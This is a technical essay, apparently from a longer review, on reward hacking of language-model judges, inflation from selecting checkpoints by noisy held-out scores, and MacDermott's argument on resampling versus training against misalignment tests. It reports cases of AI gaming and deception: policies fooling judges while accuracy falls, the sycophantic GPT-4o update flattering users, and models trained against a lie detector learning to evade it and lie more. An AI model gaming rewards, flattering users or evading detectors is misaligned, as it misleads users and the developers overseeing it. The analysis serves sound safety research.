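Fluent writing can't change an answer checker's verdict. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics against LLM judges that couldn't see the solutions. Every few steps, an exact check measured accuracy on 200 held-out problems. The table compares the judge's acceptance rate with true accuracy on those problems, before training and after 150 steps.

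| Model trained | Training judge | Accepted by the judge | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Someone watching the judge's score on unseen problems would have continued all four runs, but accuracy on the exact check gave no reason to. In 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy never rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting value, which is about one standard error. When Wang used the exact check as the reward, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so it had room to improve. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with that reward.

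Filtering alone produces the same gap. Zhou sampled 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and selected one that the judge accepted, if there was one, as in the filtering step of a filter-then-fine-tune round. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the share of programs passing hidden tests by 20 percentage points for a single sample and by 59 points for the selected programs. Selection raised the share passing the tests only from 27 to 29 percent.

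Checkers also make errors. Wang examined 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the checker had marked wrong, from runs in which the answer format had drifted, and found that the checker had misread 5.7 percent of them. Such errors differ from the judge's, so they don't hide exploitation. But if they become more common as the format drifts, they could look like a decline in quality and end training too soon.

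Most checkers also ignore how the model reached its answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies a narrow field, rules that computer systems enforce automatically, where a program can check the reason for a decision as well as the decision itself. It describes training a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened versions of such a program while the exact version scored every answer. In every replication, training on one of the weakened versions led to a lower true reward than training on the exact version. For most tasks, no program can check the reasons this way.

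### Human judgment and the GPT-4o update

People can notice faults that nobody wrote into a rubric or a test, as Liu and colleagues did by reading answers that two strong judges had rated highly. But human approval isn't fully independent of a reward model, since reward models learn from it. The form in which developers collect that approval makes a large difference.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where the company gave favorable measurements more weight than a correct human suspicion. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

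The update generally did well on automated evaluations, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compared a small group of users given the new version with users of the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and decided to launch.

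Shared error may explain the A/B result. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favor agreeable answers. The A/B tests used the same kind of ratings as one of their main measurements, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. The test users were new, but in this respect the test resembled scoring new prompts with the training reward.

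OpenAI doesn't report how much each factor contributed. It suspects that several changes, including some to memory and data, combined to cause the problem and weakened the primary reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The decision was also whether to launch a finished model, not when to stop training. Even so, the testers were right, and their vague unease was the more independent signal. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations and committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

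## How much does picking the best-scoring checkpoint inflate its score?

The highest-scoring checkpoint's held-out reward tends to be too high, even when the held-out reward is right on average, because chance probably raised that checkpoint's score. Selection optimism is the average amount by which the selected checkpoint's score exceeds what it would get on fresh prompts.

Picking the best-scoring of eight equally good checkpoints with independent noise inflates its score by about 1.4 times the standard error of a single score. The inflation is usually smaller within one training run, because the checkpoints answer the same prompts and some are clearly worse than others.

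### The highest of several noisy scores

Write each score as true quality plus noise, and suppose the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If k checkpoints are equally good, the winner is simply the one with the most favorable noise, so selection optimism is the average of the largest noise term, M. A short argument limits how big this can be. For any positive number λ,

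e^(λ·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(λM)] ≤ k · e^(λ²σ²/2)

where E means the average. The left-hand inequality holds because the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. The right-hand one holds because the largest of k positive numbers is at most their sum, and each of the k terms averages e^(λ²σ²/2) for normal noise. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (log k)/λ + λσ²/2. The right side is smallest at λ = √(2 log k)/σ, where it becomes

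E[M] ≤ σ√(2 log k)

The argument never assumes that the noise terms are independent, so the bound also covers checkpoints with related errors. For independent noise the exact averages are lower:

| Equally good checkpoints | Selection optimism, independent noise | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 1.67σ |
| 8 | 1.42σ | 2.04σ |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 2.35σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |

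Selection optimism grows slowly with the number of checkpoints. Going from 8 to 16 adds about a third of a standard error, while quadrupling the number of prompts halves σ and therefore every optimism value in the table. A developer who waits for a second decline before stopping therefore adds little optimism by including the extra checkpoints.

Stopping early also limits the number of checkpoints to choose from. If quality has leveled off and the noise is independent, a developer who stops at the first decline in score evaluates 2.7 checkpoints on average, and the score of the one they keep is inflated by an average of 0.74σ.

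### Why shared prompts help

With 500 held-out prompts and a true accuracy of 70 percent, a checkpoint's score has a standard error of 2.05 points. If eight equally good checkpoints were each scored on a separate set of 500 prompts, the highest score would overstate true accuracy by 2.9 points on average.

Developers normally test every checkpoint on the same prompts, so the scores share some of their noise. An unusually easy set of prompts, for example, raises all eight scores together. This shared noise can't change which checkpoint scores best, and it averages to zero over many possible sets of prompts. Only the rest of the noise produces selection optimism. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the optimism is √(1 − ρ) times the figure for independent noise.

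Suppose that for any two of these checkpoints, exactly one is right on 20 percent of the prompts, as in the earlier example of a two-point decline. The correlation between their scores is then about 0.52, and selection optimism falls from 2.9 points to 2.0.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this similarity for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, so they differed on 15 percent. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have differed on 38 percent. For equally accurate classifiers, that reduction would cut selection optimism by more than a third.

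The checkpoints of one run share a starting model and much of their training data, so they probably agree more than those classifiers, which came from different designs. But when the models sample their answers at random, each checkpoint's score has its own noise, and two checkpoints can differ on a prompt by luck alone. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint doesn't cancel this noise, but scoring several answers per prompt reduces it.

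### A clear winner is inflated less

So far the checkpoints have been equally good, which is the case where luck has the most influence over the choice. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a bound that takes account of how much luck matters:

selection optimism ≤ σ√(2I)

Here I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice of checkpoint and the noisy scores. It measures how strongly the noise determines which checkpoint the developer keeps. The bound applies to any way of choosing, including informal ones such as looking at a plot.

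When we select the checkpoint with the highest score, I equals the entropy of the choice, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that checkpoint i wins. Eight equally good checkpoints each win with probability 1/8, so I is log 8 and the bound is 2.04σ, as before. If one checkpoint wins 93 percent of the time and the other seven win 1 percent each, I drops to 0.39 and the bound to 0.88σ. Russo and Zou simulated a choice among 1,000 candidates, only one of which was truly better than the rest. The selected candidate's score was less inflated as the better candidate's lead grew from one standard deviation to four.

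If the developer chooses a checkpoint on one set of prompts and reports its score on an independent set, such as a final test set, the choice carries no information about the noise in the reported score. Both I and the bias are then zero, however many checkpoints the developer compared.

### An inflated report and a worse choice

Selection optimism inflates the reported score, but the developer may still have kept the best checkpoint. If eight checkpoints are equally good, for example, the reported score is inflated by up to 1.42σ even though picking any other checkpoint would have been no better. Conversely, a developer who picks a checkpoint at random gets an unbiased score for it but quite possibly a bad model.

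The distinction comes from Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). They worked with small classifiers that have a few settings to tune. They wrote that their methods were not new, but they showed how large both effects can be.

To show the worse choice, they generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples and tuned a classifier's settings on each, step by step, to lower its cross-validation error (the error on examples left out of training in turn). That error kept falling, but the true error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because later adjustments fitted peculiarities of the sample. The curve looks much like overoptimization, although the criterion had no systematic flaw to exploit, only random error.

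On a heart-disease dataset, giving the classifier a separate setting for each of 13 features improved its score on the selection criterion but raised its test error from the simpler version's 16.7 percent to 22.8 percent.

Cawley and Talbot demonstrated this inflation by tuning just two settings on all the data before running the evaluation. On a breast-cancer dataset, the measured error was 1.2 points lower than under a proper procedure. Three competing kinds of classifier differed by only about 0.2 points on the same dataset, so the flawed procedure could easily have determined which one looked best.

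Choosing among eight checkpoints leaves much less opportunity for a lucky score than tuning 13 continuous settings, so the heart-disease result does not predict how much early stopping inflates the score. Another point from the same paper does apply to early stopping. A steady criterion that is wrong by a constant can be better for selection than an unbiased but noisy one, because a held-out reward that overrates every checkpoint by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

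### Two checkpoints with known quality

In the illustrative best-of-4 run from the second section, the gain in gold reward is 1.00 after round 4 and 0.88 after round 6. Suppose a developer has only these two checkpoints, and each one's held-out score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The difference between the scores then averages 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or 0.141. The developer picks round 6 when noise reverses the order, which happens 20 percent of the time. Each such mistake lowers the gold reward by 0.12, so the average loss is 0.024. The winner's score is inflated on average by the standard deviation of the difference times the height of the standard normal curve at 0.12/0.141, or 0.039. On average, the developer reports a gain of 1.016 for a checkpoint whose true gain is 0.976.

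Changing the gap between the checkpoints shows how differently the two effects behave:

| True gap | Worse checkpoint wins | Average gold loss | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | no worse one | 0.000 | 0.056 |
| 0.04 | 39% | 0.016 | 0.054 |
| 0.12 | 20% | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| 0.20 | 8% | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 0.40 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Picking the best-scoring checkpoint inflates its score most when the checkpoints are equally good. The average loss from picking the wrong checkpoint is greatest when the gap in quality is moderate, because a wrong pick loses little when the gap is small and rarely happens when the gap is large. A gap of 0.12 is close to the worst case for this amount of noise, and the average loss there is less than 3 percent of the best available gain.

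Sharing prompts reduces both the average loss and the average inflation. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the average loss drops to 0.014 and the average inflation to 0.019.

The inflation in the table is always at least as large as the quality lost by choosing the wrong checkpoint. This holds for any number of checkpoints, as long as each score is right on average, because the highest score then averages at least the true quality of the best checkpoint. The bound σ√(2 log k) therefore limits the average loss in quality as well as the average inflation. Shared error breaks this guarantee because the scores are then wrong on average.

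When the developer chooses among all eight checkpoints of the best-of-4 run, with the same independent noise, they pick the true best one only 36 percent of the time. Most of the mistakes are harmless, because 85 percent of the time they pick round 3, 4 or 5, each of which has a true gain of at least 0.95. The chosen checkpoint's true gain averages 0.97 and its reported gain averages 1.08. The inflation is 0.10, compared with 0.14 for eight equally good checkpoints. Russo and Zou's bound also falls, but only from 0.20 to 0.17.

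### Faults that the score doesn't measure

Averages can hide a rare but serious fault, such as a habit of inventing medical doses. The chosen checkpoint can have the fault only if at least one of the k candidates has it, so

P(chosen checkpoint has the fault) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k

where pᵢ is the chance that checkpoint i has it. This is the union bound, and it holds for every selection rule and every pattern of correlation. With eight candidates and a 1 percent chance for each, the chosen checkpoint has the fault at most 8 percent of the time.

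The chance of selecting a checkpoint with the fault reaches 8 percent only if no two candidates share the fault and the held-out score always favors the one that has it. If the score is unrelated to the fault, the chance stays at 1 percent. Neighboring checkpoints also tend to share faults. In the extreme case, a fault never goes away once the model acquires it, so if any candidate has the fault, the last one does too, and choosing from the whole run is no riskier than keeping the last checkpoint.

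The same inequality gives error bars that stay valid after selecting the best checkpoint. With 500 prompts and 70 percent accuracy, a 95 percent interval for one checkpoint chosen in advance is about ±4.0 points. An interval wide enough to cover all eight checkpoints at once, including the one that scores best, is about ±5.6 points. The correction hardly matters with very large test sets. Mania and colleagues calculated that ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to estimate the accuracy of 257,397 models to within one point, all at once, with 95 percent probability, and that accounting for the models' similarity roughly quadruples this number.

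Their calculation holds only if nobody designs the models in response to earlier scores on the same images. This is nearly true within one run, because the held-out score affects when training ends but not what the model learns. It is no longer true when people use the same held-out data to guide many runs.

### Seventy-five supervised runs

Chang and colleagues also measured selection optimism directly, using 75 supervised fine-tuning runs on mathematics and commonsense questions with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most runs had 10 or 11 checkpoints, and a few had 31. In a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy, so careful selection seems worthwhile.

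For each run, they split the test questions randomly into halves, chose a checkpoint using one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. They averaged the results over 200 splits. They also tried choosing the checkpoint whose answers most often matched the most common answer among all the checkpoints, instead of the most accurate one. This method needs no answer key.

| Checkpoint chosen by | Gain over the last checkpoint, questions used to choose | Gain, other questions |
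|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +1.33 | +0.05 |
| Agreement among checkpoints | +0.28 | −0.03 |

Almost all of the apparent gain from choosing a checkpoint by accuracy disappeared on questions that weren't used to choose it. The 95 percent interval for the remaining gain is −0.22 to 0.34 points, so selection may have helped or hurt slightly. Choosing by agreement inflated the score much less, but it produced no clear improvement either.

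The measured inflation of 1.3 points is in line with the theory. In most of the runs, each half had about 660 questions. At an accuracy of, say, 75 percent, the standard error of one score is 1.7 points, and picking the best of 11 equally good checkpoints with independent noise would inflate its score by 2.7 points on average. The measured inflation is about half that, as one would expect from checkpoints that make many of the same mistakes and are not all equally good.

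Choosing by validation loss again did worse than keeping the last checkpoint, with a difference of −0.76 points in these 75 runs (interval −1.32 to −0.22). More validation data barely helps. In the 60 mathematics runs described earlier, going from 32 to about 310 validation examples improved the choice by loss by only 0.05 points. The problem is therefore that loss favors the wrong checkpoint, not chance in the validation sample. Shi and Chen (2026), in *Paritok-4B*, likewise released a checkpoint that did well on unfamiliar data instead of the one with the best loss.

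Extra validation data helps more when choosing by accuracy, but even with a larger pool, it's unclear whether this beats keeping the last checkpoint. In 12 runs on grade-school mathematics, choosing by accuracy on 1,024 distinct questions gave a checkpoint that was on average 0.35 points better than the last one, but the interval (−0.36 to 1.34) includes zero. Across the 19 combinations of model and training setup in the mathematics runs, choosing by accuracy beat the last checkpoint in 9 and lost to it in 10.

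### A case with almost no inflation

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, reached a more reassuring result. They trained small add-on modules that make a fine-tuned language model describe behaviors it has learned, such as switching to French after a certain trigger. They saved eight checkpoints per training run, one every 25 steps. The score was the share of 100 prompts for which at least one of five responses described the right behavior.

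Choosing a checkpoint and reporting its score on the same 100 prompts could inflate the score. As a check, the prompts were split into random halves 200 times, and each time a checkpoint was chosen on one half and scored on the other. In every setting, the average score on the held-out half was within 0.003 of the reported score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The test is weaker than it looks because it compares the held-out half with the full set of prompts, which contains that half. Any difference between the two halves therefore shows up at only half its size. Also, a fixed checkpoint's average score over many random halves must be close to its score on the full set, so if the same checkpoint wins most splits, the two figures will agree almost automatically. In one setting, a single checkpoint won 156 of the 200 splits.

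Inflation should also be small here, for two reasons. Russo and Zou's bound is small when there is a clear winner, as when one checkpoint wins most of the splits. The researchers also chose the checkpoint using one response per prompt but reported the best of five, so luck in the single response only partly carried over to the reported score. Their result is compatible with Chang and colleagues' because selection optimism depends on how close the candidates are, and most of Chang and colleagues' late checkpoints were probably too close to tell apart.

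### What selection is worth when later rounds do damage

Chang and colleagues' runs had no reward to exploit, so selecting the best-scoring checkpoint had little benefit. The best-of-4 run shows how much that benefit depends on where training ends. The figures below again assume independent noise of 0.1 in each score and no shared error.

| Training ends after | True gain, last checkpoint | True gain, chosen checkpoint | Reported gain, chosen checkpoint |
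|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Round 8 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.08 |

If training ends at the peak, choosing the best-scoring checkpoint is 0.02 worse than keeping the last one, though it appears 0.06 better. If training continues to round 8, the same procedure with the same noise gains 0.32 over the last checkpoint, about a third of the best possible gain. The inflation is similar in both cases. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of selection is therefore illusory in runs that end near their peak, but this doesn't generalize to runs that continue well past it.

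Selecting a checkpoint by validation reward doesn't always help in reinforcement learning. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained three models of up to about a billion parameters on mathematics problems and saved 10 checkpoints per run. For the models trained on GSM8K, they compared the checkpoint with the highest validation reward to the last checkpoint on four other benchmarks. The chosen checkpoint scored higher in six of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark and lower in the other six, and the average difference was less than 0.1 points. Results varied widely between repeated runs, and one of the benchmarks has only 50 problems, so the comparison could have missed modest gains or losses.

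No one seems to have run Chang and colleagues' split-half test on filter-then-fine-tune rounds that overoptimize a learned reward. The calculation above suggests that picking the best-scoring checkpoint would give a large real gain in those rounds, but only if the held-out reward captures most of the damage from overoptimization.

### When the inflated score matters

A developer who only wants the best available checkpoint can ignore an overstatement that is the same for every checkpoint. The overstatement matters when someone compares the score with a release threshold, an earlier model or a rival method.

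*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives an example of the last kind. It compares 24 variants of reinforcement learning for training reasoning models and recalculates the results under different rules for choosing checkpoints. Picking the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised the average score by 1.98 points for the established methods and 1.71 for the new ones, compared with taking every checkpoint at the same point in training. The main conclusions held, but several differences of less than a point reversed. Some of the increase may be real improvement, but there is no way to tell how much because the same benchmarks were used to choose the checkpoints and to score them. In Chang and colleagues' runs, a similar increase was almost entirely optimism.

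If a paper picks the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, its scores also come from several different models, so a user can't get all of those scores from one model.

Developers can avoid this inflation by reporting results on data they didn't use to choose the checkpoint. Park and colleagues reported accuracy on separate benchmarks, so lucky scores during selection could not raise the published figures.

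When prompts are scarce, reserving some for a final test makes the choice of checkpoint less reliable. In the earlier example of checkpoints with gains of 1.00 and 0.88, suppose the noise of 0.1 comes from using every available prompt for the choice. If the developer sets half the prompts aside for the final test, the noise in the selection scores rises to 0.14, and the average loss of gold reward rises from 0.024 to 0.033. The extra loss is less than 1 percent of the gain, and the reported score is right on average instead of 0.039 too high. Scoring new answers to the old prompts avoids the need to reserve any, but it corrects only part of the inflation. It removes the luck of sampling, but a checkpoint chosen because the prompts happened to suit it will still score too high.

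## Is choosing by a signal as harmful as training on it?

Training on a score tends to ruin it as a measure of quality, because the model learns whatever raises the score, even where the score is wrong. Picking a checkpoint by its held-out score also favors whatever raises that score, but Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that choosing is different in kind from training. His argument holds for independent training runs. Whether it holds for checkpoints of one run depends largely on whether the choice influences later training.

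### Discarding whole runs

MacDermott's example concerns a test for misalignment, which here means goals that conflict with what the developers intended. Suppose developers have a long list of training ideas, 10 percent of which produce an aligned model. Aligned models pass the test 90 percent of the time, and misaligned models pass 10 percent of the time. The test is easy to get around, because for every misaligned model that fails, there is another misaligned model with almost the same weights that passes.

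One strategy is to pick an idea at random, train a model, test it once at the end, and start again with another idea if it fails. Of 100 models trained this way, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass the test. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass. Half of the 18 passing models are aligned, so the first model to pass has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. Finding it takes between five and six training runs on average.

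The other strategy is to add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Training can then satisfy the penalty by changing a misaligned model just enough to pass while leaving it misaligned. If that always happens, every model passes and the chance of alignment stays at 10 percent. MacDermott presents the 10 percent figure as likely rather than proven, since nobody can be sure how the penalty would change training.

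He compares the two strategies to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. If they get no warning, most of those who succeed do speak French. But if a poster announces the sentence and a large prize, anyone with a phone can look up the translation.

MacDermott concedes that resampling doesn't help much if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass the test as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Combining tests could help. Suppose there are ten tests, and aligned models pass each one 90 percent of the time and misaligned models 45 percent. If the tests err independently, a model that passes all ten has a 91 percent chance of being aligned, though developers would have to train about 260 models to find one that passes. It is hard to make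 tests err independently, as the experiments with panels of judges showed.

### When the candidates fail together

The calculation treats each training idea as an independent draw with a 10 percent chance of success. But the same community comes up with all the ideas, so they may succeed or fail together. If they do, each failed run is evidence that the remaining ideas are bad too.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that half the ideas work and an 80 percent chance that none do. The average success rate is still 10 percent, and if the first model passes the test, it still has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. But if three models fail and the fourth passes, the fourth has only a 16 percent chance of being aligned, and a model that passes after five failures has a 6 percent chance. Developers who keep trying ideas until a model passes end up with an aligned model 18 percent of the time,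 because when no idea works, a misaligned model eventually passes.

Repeated filter-then-fine-tune runs can easily be correlated in this way. If a developer discards a run and starts again with the same reward model, prompts and threshold, changing only the random seed, the new run will probably exploit the same errors.

### When training on the test might be better

A published reply to MacDermott puts the comparison in terms of odds:

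odds of alignment after passing = (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes) × odds of alignment before the test

For resampling, this gives odds of (0.9/0.1) × (1/9) = 1, or 50 percent. Training on the test probably makes the test less informative, but it may also make more of the models aligned, so both factors change. If training makes the test useless, so that the ratio falls from 9 to 1, training still beats resampling as long as more than half the resulting models are aligned. If the ratio falls only to 3, training beats resampling as long as more than 25 percent are aligned.

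The reply suggests that training on a test could raise the base rate this much if developers do it early, while the model is too weak to fake the test and its values are still forming. It also rejects the opposite rule, that training on the test is always better. A developer who can afford only one run can't discard it, so only the base rate matters to them.

Some evidence suggests that the outcome depends on the test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an online essay that retells MacDermott's argument, describes experiments by the research group FAR in which language models were trained against a lie detector. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85 percent of the time. Under better conditions, such as a detector that caught more than about 80 percent of lies, they lied less than 25 percent of the time. The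 10 percent figure in MacDermott's example therefore describes a test that is easy to evade, and training against a more accurate one can do some good.

### The first to pass or the highest score

The developers MacDermott describes accept the first model that passes. Most developers who use validation data instead look for the highest score and use earlier scores to decide what to try next. MacDermott acknowledges this but thinks ordinary validation is still closer to random search than to gradient descent.

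Choosing the highest-scoring candidate can be much worse than accepting the first one that passes. Suppose 89 percent of candidates are poor and score 0.5, 10 percent are good and score 0.9, and 1 percent exploit the test and score 1.0. The table shows what developers end up with under different selection rules.

| Rule | Good | Exploits the test | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to score above 0.8 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
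| Highest of 10 | 59% | 10% | 31% |
| Highest of 23 | 73% | 21% | 7% |
| Highest of 100 | 37% | 63% | 0% |

If developers accept the first model that passes, the chance that it is good is the same however many candidates they try. If they choose the highest-scoring model instead, that chance peaks at about 23 candidates and then falls, as gold reward does under strong best-of-n selection. Accepting the first pass is safe only with a moderate threshold. If the threshold were 0.95, every model that passed would be exploiting the test.

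Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove that picking the highest-scoring of k independent candidates increases misalignment if higher-scoring candidates are more often misaligned, and reduces it if they are less often misaligned. Either effect grows with k. The table shows a mixed case, in which quality first improves with the score and then collapses at the highest scores. Africa and Mani state the result for several answers from one model, but the proof also holds for independently trained models.

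Gao and colleagues found with best-of-n sampling that selecting by a signal can do harm even without gradient updates. MacDermott's resampling is safer because it stops at a moderate threshold and needs few candidates.

### Checkpoints from one run

The checkpoints of a filter-then-fine-tune run are successive points on a path set by the training reward, not random draws from a list of ideas. If the model starts to exploit an error in round 4, the checkpoints from rounds 5 to 8 will probably exploit it too. Bayes' rule still applies, but a developer can't treat eight checkpoints as eight independent chances of finding a good model.

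Exploitation usually grows with the number of rounds, so a developer who finds a problem can also sensibly go back a few rounds. A developer choosing among independent runs has no such order to guide the choice.

In these methods, the training reward decides which answers to keep, and the gradient comes from imitating them. No gradient flows through the reward itself, but it still becomes unreliable because its choices determine what the model learns next. So the lack of a gradient through the held-out score doesn't guarantee that the score stays trustworthy.

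A held-out score used only to end the run and pick a checkpoint doesn't change the checkpoints themselves. With a different score, the run might end sooner or later, but each round it completed would produce the same model. Choosing among the checkpoints can favor one that exploits the held-out score, but it can't make any of them exploit it more.

Training may still raise the held-out score for the wrong reasons if that score shares errors with the training reward. In MacDermott's example, if training on a related reward raised the share of misaligned models that pass the test from 10 to 60 percent, the ratio in the odds formula would fall from 9 to 1.5. Only 14 percent of passing models would then be aligned, even though nobody trained on the test.

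### When the choice shapes the next round

Choosing by the held-out score becomes more like training on it once the score affects what the model learns next. This can happen when a developer uses the score to set the filter's threshold, to decide which branch continues, or to choose the parent, the model that generates the next round's answers.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its language models, describes how Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. The answers usually came from the previous round's best-performing checkpoint, or from the best one for a particular skill. Whatever measurement Meta used to choose that checkpoint therefore influenced the next round's training data.

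*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a more careful version. It trains a model on several sources of preference data in turn. At each stage, it holds out a quarter of the current source's examples and uses them to select a checkpoint. A lucky score on one source's examples can therefore affect only one checkpoint choice, but an error common to all the sources could still accumulate.

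The score's influence depends on how many choices a developer makes with it. The next table assumes five rounds, four options per choice and 1,000 prompts.

| Use of the held-out score | Choices made with it | Affects later training? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the five checkpoints at the end | 1 | No |
| Pick one of four filter thresholds each round | 5 | Yes |
| Pick one of four branches each round | 5 | Yes |
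| Pick one of four answers to every prompt each round | 5,000 | Yes |

In the last row, the held-out reward has simply become a training reward. The two middle rows involve far fewer choices, but even a small number of choices per round can add up to training. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with a method that repeats three steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each.
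2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Add the 30 noise patterns to the original weights, each in proportion to how far its copy scored above or below average.

In tests by Qiu and colleagues, the method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 10.0 to 60.5 percent without calculating gradients. The best reinforcement learning method they tested reached 32.5 percent. They also report less exploitation of the reward than under reinforcement learning, so the form of selection may matter as well as its strength.

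### Copying the better branch

Population-based training combines ordinary training with selection between copies of a model. The copies train in parallel, and the weaker ones periodically adopt the weights of the stronger ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method partly so that developers could steer training by a score that gradient descent can't optimize directly.

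They illustrate this with a model that has two weights, x and y. Its true quality is 1.2 − x² − y², which is highest when both weights are zero. Two workers start with both weights at 0.9, where quality is −0.42. The first worker's training objective rewards only shrinking x, and the second's rewards only shrinking y. Training alone, each worker reduces one weight to zero, leaves the other at 0.9, and ends at a quality of about 0.4.

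Jaderberg and colleagues then let the weaker worker copy the stronger one's weights every four steps and slightly change its own direction. The pair reached the best possible quality, 1.2, and most of the benefit came from the copying. A worker that copies a small x from its partner and keeps shrinking y can make both small, which neither worker could do alone. Neither worker trained on the true score, but the score determined where they ended up because it was used to choose which weights to copy.

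Repeated selection can also fit a model to its validation data. In a translation experiment, 32 workers trained for 400,000 steps and could copy one another every 2,000 steps, based on their validation scores. The best validation score was 24.23, compared with 23.71 for a carefully tuned model, and the score on a separate test set was 22.65, compared with 22.30. The test gain was about two thirds of the validation gain. Overfitting to the validation set may explain some of the difference, but the gains could also differ because the two sets contain different sentences.

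Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) directly compare choosing once with choosing repeatedly in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train eight copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, starting from deliberately poor training settings. In one version, the eight copies trained separately. In another, when a copy fell far enough behind on 229 validation puzzles, they replaced its weights with those of a stronger copy. The table shows accuracy on 998 test puzzles not used in these decisions, averaged over the last fifth of training.

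| Training settings | Separate runs, best by validation | With copying, best by validation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 45.9% | 70.5% |
| Carefully tuned | 78.0% | 77.8% |

Repeated selection produced a much better model than picking the best of eight finished runs when the settings were poor, but it made no difference to the best model when they were good. Part of the gap in the first row comes from the lack of early stopping. The separate runs improved at first and then collapsed, so a developer who went back to earlier checkpoints from those runs would have done better than 45.9 percent.

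Xu and colleagues computed their validation score by checking answers to puzzles, so it was close to measuring the quality they wanted, and choosing by it helped. Choosing by a flawed reward model would affect the result just as much, but some of that effect would come from exploiting the model's errors.

In the extreme, tuning on validation data can amount to training on it. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) describes tuning more than 50 million settings of an image classifier, one for each weight, by following gradients of the error on 50 validation images. The classifier reached 100 percent accuracy on those images and much lower accuracy on the test set.

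### Four branches over five rounds

Suppose a developer trains four versions of the model in every round, each from the same parent on a different random sample of answers. The version with the highest held-out score becomes the parent of the next four. After five rounds the developer has trained 20 checkpoints, and the five choices could have led to any of 4⁵ = 1,024 final models. If the developer had trained only one version per round, there would be five checkpoints to choose from.

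Keeping the best of four branches makes any outcome at most four times as likely as keeping a branch at random. Five such choices can therefore make a fault in the final model up to 1,024 times as likely. When a developer picks from a single path of five checkpoints, the risk of a fault is at most five times that of the riskiest checkpoint.

Suppose a model learns to reassure users falsely in five small steps, one per round. Each branch has a 16 percent chance of taking the next step, and a branch that does always gets a higher held-out score than one that doesn't. Without selection, the model takes all five steps in about 1 run in 10,000. If the highest-scoring of four branches is kept each round, the chance of taking the next step rises to about 50 percent, and the model takes all five in about 3.2 percent of runs, roughly 300 times as often. Selecting a checkpoint from a single path can't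 increase the risk in this example, because only the last checkpoint can have taken all five steps.

The full factor of 1,024 is an idealization that requires every step to be rare, the held-out score to always favor it, and all later models to inherit it. Branches from the same parent also tend to be similar, and if all four take a step or all four miss it, choosing among them has no effect on that step. For a fault that appears in a single jump, selection multiplies the risk by about four.

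Ordinary variation between branches gives an estimate between these extremes. Suppose each branch changes the held-out score by an independent, normally distributed amount, which its descendants inherit. Keeping the best of four branches gains 1.03 standard deviations per round, or 5.1 over five rounds. To gain as much by training complete runs separately and picking the best, the developer would need nearly 60 runs, while branching uses only as much compute as four.

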